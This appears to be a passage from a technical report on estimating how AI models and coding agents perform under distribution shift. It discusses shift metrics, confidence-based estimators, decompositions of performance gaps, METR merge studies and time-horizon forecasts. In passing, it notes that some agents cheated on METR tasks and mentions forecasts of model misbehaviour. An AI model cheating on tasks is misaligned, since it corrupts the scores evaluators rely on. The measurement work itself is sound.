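Suppose every reading x becomes ax + b, where a is positive. The mean m becomes am + b and the standard deviation s becomes a · s, so the standardised readings are the same as before. The network therefore gives the same output, and converting it back gives f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b. Mathematicians call this property affine equivariance.

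For example, a model sees readings of 100, 110 and 120 vehicles and predicts 130, but the true number is 128. If every reading and the true number rise by 1,000, the model predicts 1,130 instead of 1,128. The error is still 2 vehicles, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1,000. Doubling every reading and the true number would double the error, but the error would be the same percentage of the traffic.

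The researchers confirmed this property in the released models. Doubling the inputs exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to the inputs changed its error by 0.78%, a difference the researchers attribute to rounding in the model's arithmetic. TimesFM, which updates its mean and standard deviation as it reads the series, deviated by less than 2 parts in 10 million.

Within each of these datasets, Wasserstein-1 ranks the shifts in the same order as the difference in means does. It therefore mostly measures changes in level, which the models remove before they forecast. An embedding distance would have the same problem in an evaluation of coding agents if it mostly measured the style of the tickets and the agents worked equally well with any style.

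Measuring the distance on standardised readings did not help. The correlation was −0.56 for Wasserstein-1 and −0.44 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which suggests that standardisation is not the whole explanation. Standardisation explains how a large distance can be harmless, but not why performance got worse on LargeST-SD weekends.

An experiment with Graph WaveNet, a model trained on each dataset, gives a better clue. Its average weekend error was about 15 vehicles per 15 minutes when the training data included weekends, and about 29 when the same amount of data came only from weekdays. Weekend traffic seems to follow patterns that the model has to learn from examples. A distance between two sets of readings can't measure such patterns, because it ignores the order of the readings. If Saturday had the same traffic levels as a weekday but its rush started three hours later, the distance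 between them would be zero.

### Comparing the loss with a simple baseline

Off-peak traffic is easier to forecast for every method in the study, including one that just uses historical averages. A drop in a model's error on off-peak traffic may therefore have little to do with how well the model handles the shift.

To allow for this, the researchers also measured skill, which compares a model's error with that of the historical average in the same setting. The correlation between severity and loss of skill was +0.02 (p = 0.98), so the negative relationship disappeared but no useful positive one appeared. With only nine settings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.7.

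The comparison also changes which shifts count as failures. With other sensors in METR-LA, the historical average lost even more accuracy than the two models, so the setting was simply harder. LargeST-SD weekends still had the largest loss of skill. The historical average had an error of 21.57 vehicles there, compared with 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2. Someone who chose either model based on weekday results would have done better at weekends with the historical average.

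Measuring the outcome differently also reverses one of the results. In LargeST-SD off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34%, but its error relative to the amount of traffic rose by 63%, because there were fewer vehicles. Whether this shift is harmful therefore depends on whether a planner cares about absolute or relative error.

Someone evaluating a coding agent can make the same kind of comparison by also giving an older agent the tasks from both settings. If both agents lose 10 points, the new tasks are probably harder for agents in general. If only the new agent does, it has a weakness in the new setting that the older one doesn't. A company choosing between agents needs to know how much each loses relative to the other, but a company deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know its actual success rate.

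### A correlation across datasets

Distances sometimes correlate with performance. *Severe but Harmless* cites a study of time-series datasets by Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), who reported a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of pretrained forecasting models. They compared separate datasets, not conditions within one deployment.

Both findings can be correct. Datasets about different subjects may differ in many ways, so a large distance can indicate unfamiliar patterns as well as a different level. Within one road network, the distance may mostly reflect how busy the roads are. A correlation of 0.60 leaves about 64% of the variation in loss unexplained. The distance could help a team choose which of several unfamiliar datasets to test first, but the team would still need to check whether it predicts loss for shifts within a single dataset.

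### Two hospitals are two shifts

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* shows how easy it is to overcount the evidence. The researchers measured shift and performance in 20 batches of images from each of two new hospitals, each of which used a different scanner. As described earlier, images from both hospitals scored far above the baseline, but the model became much worse at only one.

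The model's AUC for detecting tumours fell by 0.23 to 0.25 in every batch at the first new hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second. MMD and Wasserstein distance were about the same at both hospitals, so they couldn't distinguish the harmful shift from the harmless one. Mahalanobis distance was higher at the hospital where the model did slightly better, so it ranked the two shifts in the wrong order.

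The 40 batches cover only two hospitals, two scanners and two outcomes. The small differences between batches from the same hospital show that sampling noise is low, but they give no information about a third hospital. The study refutes the claim that a large distance always means a large loss, but it can't be used to estimate how often a large distance would be a false alarm.

The model's predictions explain the difference better than the images do. At the first hospital, its estimated probabilities of a tumour moved towards 50% for both healthy and cancerous tissue, so the two groups overlapped, while at the second hospital the groups stayed well apart. This is why the confidence indicator described in the previous section moved in the same direction as performance.

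### Difference of confidences

Several years earlier, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) compared distances and confidence as predictors of accuracy. They tested 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each classifier, they fitted a line relating a shift score to the fall in accuracy on artificially corrupted images, then used the line to predict accuracy on other images.

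Their own score uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on the evaluation data minus the average confidence on the new data:

DoC = average confidence under P − average confidence under Q.

The simplest way to use DoC is to subtract it from the known accuracy. Suppose the agent that sorts bug reports is right 75% of the time in the test, with an average confidence of 85%, and its average confidence in deployment is 78%. DoC is the difference in confidence, 7 points, so the predicted accuracy in deployment is 68%. Using the deployment confidence itself as the prediction would give 78%. Subtracting DoC corrects for overconfidence, provided that the agent is overconfident by the same amount in both settings.

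The table gives each method's average prediction error in percentage points. The middle column covers types of corruption that were not used to fit the lines.

| Method | Error on new corruptions | Error on natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy stays the same | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Classifier test, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Classifier test, proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 |
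| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as DoC on new corruptions, but its average error tripled on natural shifts, such as sketches and newly collected photographs. On those shifts it was less accurate than average confidence, which needs no fitted line. Testing only on corruptions would therefore have overstated how well Fréchet distance predicts accuracy. MMD also did worse than average confidence, though their uncertainty ranges overlap.

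The classifier tests had some of the highest correlations with the fall in accuracy across natural shifts, yet they gave the worst predictions. A high correlation means that some line fits the points well, but the line learned from corrupted images did not fit the natural shifts. Predictions from the proxy A-distance were worse than assuming that accuracy never changes. An evaluator should therefore test the fitted line on a different kind of shift from those used to fit it, as step 5 requires if the score will be used in unfamiliar deployments.

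This evidence against distances has limits. Guillory and colleagues used a simple version of MMD that compares only the average embeddings, so a better kernel might do better. Their six natural test sets include three versions of one dataset, so the comparison rests on about four independent shifts, despite its 12 classifiers. DoC also has clear failures. Its average error was 39 points on photographs that other researchers had chosen because a classifier got them wrong, although the distances did much worse.

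### Thresholds and agreement

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is the method from Garg and colleagues described in the previous section. With t as its confidence threshold, the rule is:

share of evaluation cases with confidence below t = error rate under P

predicted error rate under Q = share of deployment cases with confidence below t.

If 34% of the bug reports in deployment fall below t, for example, ATC predicts 66% accuracy.

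Another method uses agreement between two models, h and h′, that developers trained in the same way but with different random starting points. It predicts that accuracy equals the share of cases where the two give the same answer:

predicted accuracy under Q = share of deployment cases with h(x) = h′(x).

This works if the models' confidence is well calibrated on the new data, but it fails if the two models make the same mistakes, because it then counts their agreement as success.

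Garg and colleagues compared these methods on several kinds of data. They first adjusted each model's confidence on the original data with temperature scaling, which uses one number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. The table shows the average prediction errors in percentage points. Living-17 has 17 categories of living things, and its harder version tests the model on kinds absent from training, such as new breeds within a familiar category.

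| Data | Average confidence | DoC | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but its average error more than tripled when the test contained new kinds of living thing. That test resembles a deployment with tasks that the evaluation did not cover, which is where users most need a prediction. In a separate comparison, fitting a line to labelled examples of familiar kinds reduced DoC's error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting.

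Whether ATC works depends on how confidence changes. Garg and colleagues prove that it estimates accuracy correctly in a simplified setting where a misleading cue becomes more or less reliable. In the same setting, ATC overestimates accuracy if the useful feature covers a narrower range of values in deployment.

### Using distance to find unfamiliar cases

A distance can still improve these estimates if the evaluator computes it for each case instead of for the whole deployment. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a per-case distance check to ATC because a model may be confidently wrong about a case unlike anything in its training data.

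For each new case, the estimator computes the average distance between the case's embedding and those of its 25 nearest neighbours in the training data. It counts the case as correct only if the model's confidence is above ATC's threshold and the distance is below a cut-off that 99% of the original validation cases fall below. The best version uses a separate cut-off for each category.

On image tasks with 18 to 259 models each, this check reduced prediction error by a median of 30% for ATC and 13% for the agreement method. The improvement was greatest for some large shifts. When models trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, ATC's average error fell from 49.5 to 16.0 points.

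The check made ATC worse on photographs from wildlife cameras, where the error rose from 7.2 to 9.1 points. Some animals were missing from the validation data, so the cut-offs were unreliable. The check can only lower an accuracy estimate, because it counts every distant case as a failure. If the model handles many of these cases well, the estimate will be too low.

These results are consistent with the traffic study. A single distance for a whole deployment combines changes that affect error with changes that don't, and in the traffic study it could grow without any change in error. The distance check instead flags individual predictions for which the model's confidence is unreliable, and the rest of the estimate comes from the model's own outputs. An evaluator of a coding agent could use the check to find tickets unlike any test task and have people grade those first.

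### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers predict performance from how other models behave under the same shift. If many models are tested in both settings, a plot of their deployment accuracy against their evaluation accuracy often forms nearly a straight line. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, describe this pattern, which Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line". The relationship is

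Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = slope · Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + intercept,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 0, a model with 90% accuracy in the evaluation would have 83% in deployment, and one with 95% would have 89%.

The line is exact in a simple case. Suppose there are two classes with normally distributed features, centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)). If deployment multiplies the centres by α and all the standard deviations by γ, it multiplies the expression inside Φ by α/γ for every classifier, so all the classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ. If the direction of the centres or the shape of the covariance changes, some classifiers lose more than others and they no longer all lie on one line.

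Fitting the line normally requires labels from deployment. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate of agreement between pairs of models often follows almost the same one. An evaluator can compute agreement without labels, fit the line to it, and use that line to predict each model's deployment accuracy from its known evaluation accuracy.

This method has a different use from a shift score. The line compares many models under one shift, so it can help a buyer choose between them. It doesn't predict how one model will do under different shifts, because the line's slope and intercept can differ for each shift.

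The line also fails for some shifts. Kim and colleagues examined four shifts where evaluation accuracy explained at most 40% of the variation in accuracy after the shift (R² ≤ 0.4). One of them involved the hospital images that the pathology study also uses. In the most extreme cases, models with 92% to 95% accuracy in evaluation had anywhere from 10% to 50% after the shift.

Kim and colleagues found that updating the models on unlabelled data from the new setting restored the linear relationship. On the hospital images, R² for accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.97. On images with added noise, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. The updates made the shift in the models' internal features closer to a simple change of scale, as the theory requires. But because the updates change the models, these predictions don't apply to a system deployed without them.

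Evaluators can check whether agreement follows a line before they use it to estimate performance. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) did this for corrupted images and also tested agreement measures that use all of a model's probabilities, not just its top answer. One was the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 minus the sum used in Tipton's index. Where the line fitted very well (R² above 0.95), Hellinger distance gave the best estimates in 17 of 22 shifts. But across all the corruptions of one dataset, agreement on the top answer had the lowest median error.

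Schirmer and colleagues found that a measure based on KL divergence was among the best at telling corrupted images from normal ones, but was usually the worst at estimating the error rate. A test of how well a score detects a shift therefore can't replace a test of how well it predicts performance. They also found that the linear relationship between the scores and the error rate weakened as the models' confidence became less well calibrated.

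### Applying these methods to language models and agents

Most of the evidence above comes from images and traffic. In their comparison, Garg and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to sort text into categories, on Amazon reviews and online comments. DistilBERT chooses from a short list of answers, so its confidence and agreement are easy to define.

A coding agent can take hundreds of steps to produce one change, so the probabilities of individual words don't directly give the chance that the whole change is acceptable. An evaluator could ask the agent to estimate that chance after each task, or run two agents and check whether their changes behave the same way. Both methods can fail, because an agent may misunderstand the task and still be confident, and two agents may miss the same unstated requirement.

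OpenAI's simulated deployments, described earlier, are a more recent test on language models, although they predict misbehaviour rather than success. The forecast for stated suspicion was accurate, but overall the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model, which shows why step 5 needs a baseline.

Before relying on any of these scores for the coding agent in deployment A, the company would need graded tickets from several teams. If it wants to know about only one team, grading a random sample of that team's tickets is usually a better use of its time. When the true success rate is near 50%, an estimate from 100 tickets is off by about 4 percentage points on average. That is more accurate than DoC was on natural image shifts and far more accurate than ATC was on new kinds of living thing. Grading also detects a stricter standard of success.

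## Breaking the score into parts to see what it hides

A company that has graded a sample of its own tickets knows its performance gap, but not what caused it. Five checks, given here from least to most effort, can narrow down the cause. An evaluator can first list the features behind the score, using only data it already has. With graded results, it can then report success for each kind of task, test whether single features predict success better than their total, and compare tasks with equal totals. Finally, it can run an experiment that changes one condition, which requires new runs or new grading.

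### The feature profile beside the total

The change in an average checklist total is the sum of the changes in how common each feature is. A change of +0.8 could mean that eight features each became 10 percentage points more common, or that one became 80 points more common. Reporting the separate changes next to the total takes little effort and distinguishes these cases.

A profile can also include features that the total leaves out. Average messiness is 0.8 points higher in both deployment B and deployment C than in the evaluation, but adding task length to the profile distinguishes B from C.

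| Share of tasks | Evaluation | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Long | 50% | 70% | 30% |

With 400 tickets, a share near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a change of less than about 5 points may be due to chance. In a list of 16 features, roughly one will exceed that limit even if nothing has changed. Measuring each feature's share separately also misses combinations, so the evaluator should add a row for any pair of features that probably do more harm together than apart, such as "long and messy".

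### Success by slice

A slice is a group of cases that share a feature, such as all short, tidy tasks. A new workplace, deployment E, has the task mix of B and the stricter tests of D.

| Task type | Share in evaluation | Share in E | Success in evaluation | Success in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tidy | 25% | 5% | 90% | 45% |
| Short, messy | 25% | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| Long, tidy | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
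| Long, messy | 25% | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| All | | | 52.5% | 18.25% |

If only the mix had changed, the success rates in each row would match. They have halved, so something else must have changed too.

Random samples give imprecise estimates for rare slices. A random sample of 200 tickets from E would contain only about ten short, tidy ones, and their success rate would have a standard error of 16 points. The company could instead grade 50 tickets of each type and weight the results by the true shares. The standard errors would then be 3 to 7 points for the slices and 2.6 points for the overall rate, slightly below the random sample's 2.7.

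Slices can also show that an average trend doesn't hold everywhere. In METR's study of merge decisions, the automated pass rate was 18 points above the maintainers' acceptance rate for scikit-learn and 23 points above it for Sphinx. METR reports that the gap also holds in the third project, pytest. But the gap grew by 21 points a year for Sphinx (standard error 8) and shrank by 12 points a year for scikit-learn (standard error 10).

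Guaranteeing a success rate for every slice takes far more data than estimating it. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many graded cases it takes to certify a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 95%, an evaluator needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of certifying the 90% rate. A joint guarantee takes 287 cases per slice for five slices and 450 per slice for 50. If the true rate is only 91%, each of the 50 slices needs 13,407 cases. A company with a few hundred graded tickets should therefore choose a handful of slices that matter to its decision.

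### Single features against their total

The regression described earlier gives each feature its own weight in predicting excess success. To test whether separate weights predict better than the total alone, the evaluator can fit a second model that uses only the total and compare the two models' errors on task families left out of both fits.

Comparing a single total with separately weighted features on the same tasks used to fit the weights would favour the separate weights. With 97 tasks, 16 features unrelated to success would still explain about 17% of the variation on average (16/96), and 25 such features would explain about 26%. METR's messiness total, a single number, explained 25% of the variation in its data.

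*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to find single features that explain why agents do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. GPT-5.4 explored the environment of each longer METR task and rated the task on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent could easily check its score. The paper compared these ratings with excess success, averaged over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The three features chosen in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what was expected. In the wider set, only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, passed the significance test in the expected direction, and it passed narrowly and on only one of three measures.

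The study's author still believes that some kinds of task suit agents much better than others. The ratings may have been poor, since the author checked only a limited number. Models that cheated also received zero, even on tasks they might have been able to solve. The test was demanding too, because with about 100 tasks and 25 features, a correlation must reach roughly 0.3 to stay significant after correcting for the number of tests.

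A total can predict success even when none of its features is statistically significant on its own. If 16 independent, equally variable features each have a correlation of −0.125 with excess success, their total has a correlation of √16 × −0.125 = −0.5, about the value METR found for messiness. The lack of a significant single feature is therefore no reason to discard the total. Weighting the features separately is worthwhile only if it lowers the error on new families of tasks.

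### Tasks with equal totals

The evaluator can also group tasks that have the same total and similar lengths, then measure how much success rates vary within each group. Some of this variation is due to chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task and attempts each one eight times, its success rates across tasks will have a standard deviation of about 18 points. An observed standard deviation of 30 points would leave a standard deviation of about 24 points (√(30² − 18²)) from real differences between tasks that the total doesn't capture.

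The next step is to see whether the easy tasks share features that the hard ones lack. The password and complaint-summary tasks described earlier both total 3, but the agent succeeds at 30% of one kind and 70% of the other. Suppose the evaluator has five tasks of each kind, and success rates within each kind have a standard deviation of 30 points. The 40-point difference would then have a standard error of 19, making it only just distinguishable from chance. Adding new tasks would help much more than repeating the same ten. Even a clear difference could come from a feature that isn't on the list.

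### Splitting a gap between mix and standard

Deployment E has a performance gap of −34.25 points. The slices show that both the mix and the success rates changed. To see how much each contributed, we can calculate average success for every combination of the two changes.

| | Evaluation's standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation's mix | 52.5% | 26.25% |
| Mix of B | 36.5% | 18.25% |

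If the task mix changes first, success falls by 16 points, and the stricter standard then lowers it by another 18.25. If the standard changes first, success falls by 26.25 points, and the new mix then lowers it by only 8. The mix has half the effect under the stricter standard because that standard halves the difference in success rate between easy and hard tasks, from 80 points to 40.

Neither order is more correct, so analysts often average them. The average contribution over all possible orders is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here it assigns −12 points to the mix and −22.25 to the standard. With two causes, it has a simple form:

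mix part = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · (sᵢ + s′ᵢ) / 2

conditional part = Σ (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2 · (s′ᵢ − sᵢ),

where sᵢ and s′ᵢ are the success rates on type i in the evaluation and in deployment. The two parts always add up to the gap.

The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a loss that has already happened, but in this case it overstates what changing either the standard or the mix alone would achieve. A manager who wants to know the effect of one change should use the table instead. If the company returned to the evaluation's standard and kept its own mix, success would rise by 18.25 points, compared with a Shapley value of 22.25. If it kept the strict standard and gave the agent the evaluation's mix, success would rise by 8 points, compared with a Shapley value of 12.

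A split is useful even when the gap is zero. If a workplace had the easier mix of deployment A and a standard that cut every success rate by about 23%, average success would still be 52.5%. The company would see no gap and might miss the losses caused by its standard.

### Comparing only the tasks that both settings share

The table for deployment E needs a success rate for every type of task in both settings. If deployment contains a type that the evaluation lacks, that type has no evaluation success rate, so nobody can tell whether its standard has changed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deal with this by comparing standards only on tasks common to both settings.

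They define a shared distribution, S, in which the share of type i is proportional to pᵢqᵢ / (pᵢ + qᵢ). A type has a large share in S if it is common in both settings and no share if it is absent from either. The path from evaluation to deployment then has three steps:

1. Change the mix from P to S, with the evaluation's success rates. A loss here means that tasks common to both settings are harder than the average evaluation task.
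2. Keep the mix at S and switch to the deployment's success rates. A loss here is conditional shift.
3. Change the mix from S to Q, with the deployment's success rates. A loss here comes from tasks that are rare or missing in the evaluation.

For deployment E, the shared mix is about 9% short and tidy, 28% short and messy, 28% long and tidy, and 36% long and messy. Average success falls from 52.5% to 42.2%, then to 21.1%, and finally to 18.25%, which are drops of about 10.3, 21.1 and 2.9 points. The second drop comes from conditional shift, which therefore accounts for most of the loss, as it does in the Shapley split.

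The third part matters more when deployment contains new work. Suppose 20% of a company's tickets are database migrations, which the evaluation doesn't cover, and the agent succeeds at 10% of them. The other tickets have the evaluation's mix and success rates, so the first two parts are zero. Average success is 44%, which is 8.5 points below the evaluation's, and the third part accounts for the entire loss.

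When tasks have many features, the evaluator can estimate S by training a classifier to tell evaluation tasks from deployment tasks. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a task probability c of coming from deployment. The task's weight is then c if it came from evaluation and 1 − c if it came from deployment. These weights can't exceed 1, whereas the usual weight for matching deployment, c / (1 − c), grows without limit as c approaches 1, so a few test results can dominate the estimate.

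Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. Other reasonable definitions of S would give different numbers, though they found that this rarely changed their qualitative conclusions. The method also needs graded cases from deployment, but far fewer than training a new model would.

### Attributing a gap to more than two causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) extends the Shapley approach to any number of causes. The method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. The graph splits the data distribution into mechanisms, each the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. The method estimates performance for every combination of changed and unchanged mechanisms, then averages each mechanism's contribution over all orders in which the mechanisms could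 be changed.

For the coding agent, the mechanisms could be task length, messiness given length, and success given both. In deployment E, the Shapley values are −6.5 points for length, −5.6 for messiness and −22.2 for the standard of success. Splitting the task mix into length and messiness changes the value for the standard from −22.25 to −22.18. The change would be larger if the causes interacted more strongly, so two evaluators who divide the causes differently can get different answers from the same data.

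The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, from 8 for three mechanisms to 1,024 for ten, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for long lists. They estimate unobserved combinations by reweighting the original data, which works only if those data contain every kind of case found in deployment. The method also assumes that the graph is correct, the data include every variable in it, and the mechanisms can change independently.

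The causal graph matters because the same data can fit different explanations. In one of their examples, a model predicts y as φ · x, and the average of both variables rises from μ₁ to μ₂. The change began with whichever variable causes the other. Squared error increases by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in either case, and the observed data generally can't show which variable is the cause. For a coding agent, someone who knows how the company assigns and reviews tickets has to supply the graph.

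### Changing one condition

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. The evaluator varies one condition, keeps everything else the same and measures the difference in success. To measure the effect of a stricter standard, a company can judge the same work twice. If it runs 200 of the agent's changes from the evaluation through both the original tests and deployment D's stricter tests, and the stricter tests only add rejections, the estimated difference of 26.25 points has a standard error of 3.1 points. If it used a separate set of 200 changes for each standard, the standard error would be 4.7 points.

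In METR's study of merge decisions, five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote code for 95 issues from three projects. The projects' maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. Of the AI-written changes, they reviewed those that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check that assumption, maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid code.

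Since the tasks and code were the same under both standards, the mix can't explain any of the gap. The gap was 34.9 points before adjusting for maintainers who rejected human code that had already been merged, and 24.2 points after, with a standard error of 2.7. That standard error doesn't include uncertainty in the adjustment, which depends on 47 human-written changes. With so few, the true approval rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

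The reasons for rejection show what makes up the gap. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues its changes failed only on code quality, where the earlier model's had failed the tests. Either pass rate alone would misrepresent this progress. A company might fix poor style with better instructions, whereas code that doesn't solve the problem needs a more capable agent or more human help.

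METR lists several ways the review differed from normal practice. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, the issues were old, and they may have recognised human changes the project had already accepted. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one agent set-up, and newer models may do better. METR expects better instructions and feedback could solve many of the problems.

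METR's earlier comparison of automated scoring with human review, from 2025, was less controlled. It covered 18 tasks and one model, METR's own staff judged the code, and nobody adjusted for how strict the reviewers were. The tasks were also much larger, with original human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR therefore warns against comparing the two results directly, and a difference between them wouldn't show how the standard's effect had changed over time.

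An evaluator can also change the task instead of the standard. In a hypothetical example, a company scrambles the file names in one task. The time people need rises from 25 to 50 minutes, but the agent's success rate also rises, from 40% to 55%. A checklist that counts confusing file names as a difficulty would be accurate for people but not for this agent.

The company would need about 85 attempts at each version to show that a 15-point difference wasn't due to chance. It should also make the same change to several other tasks before giving the feature a weight, because the effect may be specific to one task.

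### Choosing a remedy

The parts of a gap matter because each calls for a different response. Cai and colleagues tested this with models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They built three shifts with known causes, used their method to diagnose each one, and then applied a suitable remedy. They measured the model's accuracy in the new setting before and after each remedy.

| Cause of the shift | What the decomposition pointed to | Remedy | Before | After |
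|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people aged 25 or under in the training data | Harder cases that the training data did contain | Reweight the existing data | 69% | 80% |
| Only people aged 25 or under in the training data | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Education missing from the data; model moved from West Virginia to Maryland | Conditional shift | Record education | 61% | 70% |

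The third shift was conditional only because the data lacked a variable. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data fixed this without training on Maryland data. A company that finds conditional shift can look for an unrecorded feature, such as the need for prior context, before it concludes that its reviewers are stricter.

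Cai and colleagues also examined a method that trains an image model to represent old and new satellite photographs similarly. The method reduced the loss from changes in the representation but increased the loss from conditional shift, and the model did no better on the new photographs. An evaluator who looked only at the distance between the representations would have expected an improvement.

Priye and colleagues compared how one kind of remedy, selective prediction, performed under different shifts. A selective predictor answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case on. The models sorted requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted, with a target precision of 90%. Precision is the share of answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of cases that receive an answer.

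In one test, requests that the assistant couldn't handle rose to 30% of the total, while the requests within each kind did not change, which is called label shift. With the old confidence threshold, precision was only 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data (the graded cases used to set the threshold) with the true share of each kind restored precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. When the researchers estimated the weights instead, coverage rose to 68.7%, but precision fell to 86.7%, below the target.

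In another test, they kept the requests the same and changed some confident, correct answers into errors. Every weight based on the requests is then 1, so reweighting does nothing. At a shift severity of 5%, new labels from deployment restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% coverage. At 10%, the predictors could no longer meet the target and stopped answering altogether. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 labelled cases only 11.3% of the time.

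These shifts were artificial, and errors among the most confident answers are especially hard to avoid with a confidence threshold. Natural conditional shifts may do less damage, but reweighting can't correct for those either.

The same is true of deployment E. Reweighting the evaluation by E's task mix gives a predicted success rate of 36.5%, twice the true rate of 18.25%. To find the rest of the loss, the company has to grade the agent's work with its own tests. It can then let the agent run those tests while working, and assign long, messy tickets to people.

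## Using a shift score to extrapolate capabilities

To predict how future agents will perform in deployment, forecasters usually start from a trend measured on an evaluation, such as METR's time horizon, and correct it for distribution shift. Real conditions may shorten the horizon by a constant factor, for example to one-sixth of the benchmark horizon at every date, or they may lengthen the time it takes to double. A forecaster can't tell which of these is happening from a shift score measured on a single date, and forecasts based on the two possibilities can be years apart.

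### A lower level or a slower trend

Suppose the horizon on the evaluation is h hours today and doubles every T months. On real work, the horizon is k times shorter today and takes r times as long to double. The time until the horizon on real work reaches H hours is

months = r · T · log₂(k · H / h).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A constant penalty k adds log₂ k doublings to that number once, while a slower trend multiplies the time each doubling takes.

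Kwa and colleagues worked through an example in 2025 with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Their target was 167 hours, about a month of working time, because new employees often start to be useful after that long. That is 8 doublings away, or 4.8 years at the past rate of one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the target would be reached 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

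### From 16 hours to a month of work

A forecaster in 2026 can start from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR thought its suite could measure reliably as of May. This is only a lower bound on what the best models could do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months at one doubling every four months. The table compares this with three assumptions about real work and adds a target of 2,000 hours, about a year of working time.

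| Assumption about real work | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the benchmark | 13.5 | 28 |
| Horizon six times shorter | 24 | 38 |
| Doubling every eight months | 27 | 56 |
| Both | 48 | 76 |

The sixfold penalty delays either target by about 10 months. The slower trend delays the nearer target by 13.5 months and the farther one by 28, and the delay keeps growing for more distant targets. When both apply, the total delay is larger than the sum of the separate delays, because making up the sixfold penalty takes longer at the slower rate.

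If the best models' true horizon was already 32 hours, each forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

Kwa and colleagues concluded from their example that forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to constant factors. This is less true for closer targets. A doubling time twice as long caused as much delay as a 257-fold penalty with 8 doublings to go, but it causes only as much as a tenfold penalty with 3.4 to go. A forecaster who cares about the next year or two therefore needs a good estimate of the level as well as the doubling time.

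The trend on the benchmark is also uncertain. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the nearer target is about 24 months away, the same as with the sixfold penalty. When METR (2026) introduced its enlarged suite in January, it found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days, but it reused the old estimates for pre-2023 models, so the two trends share some data.

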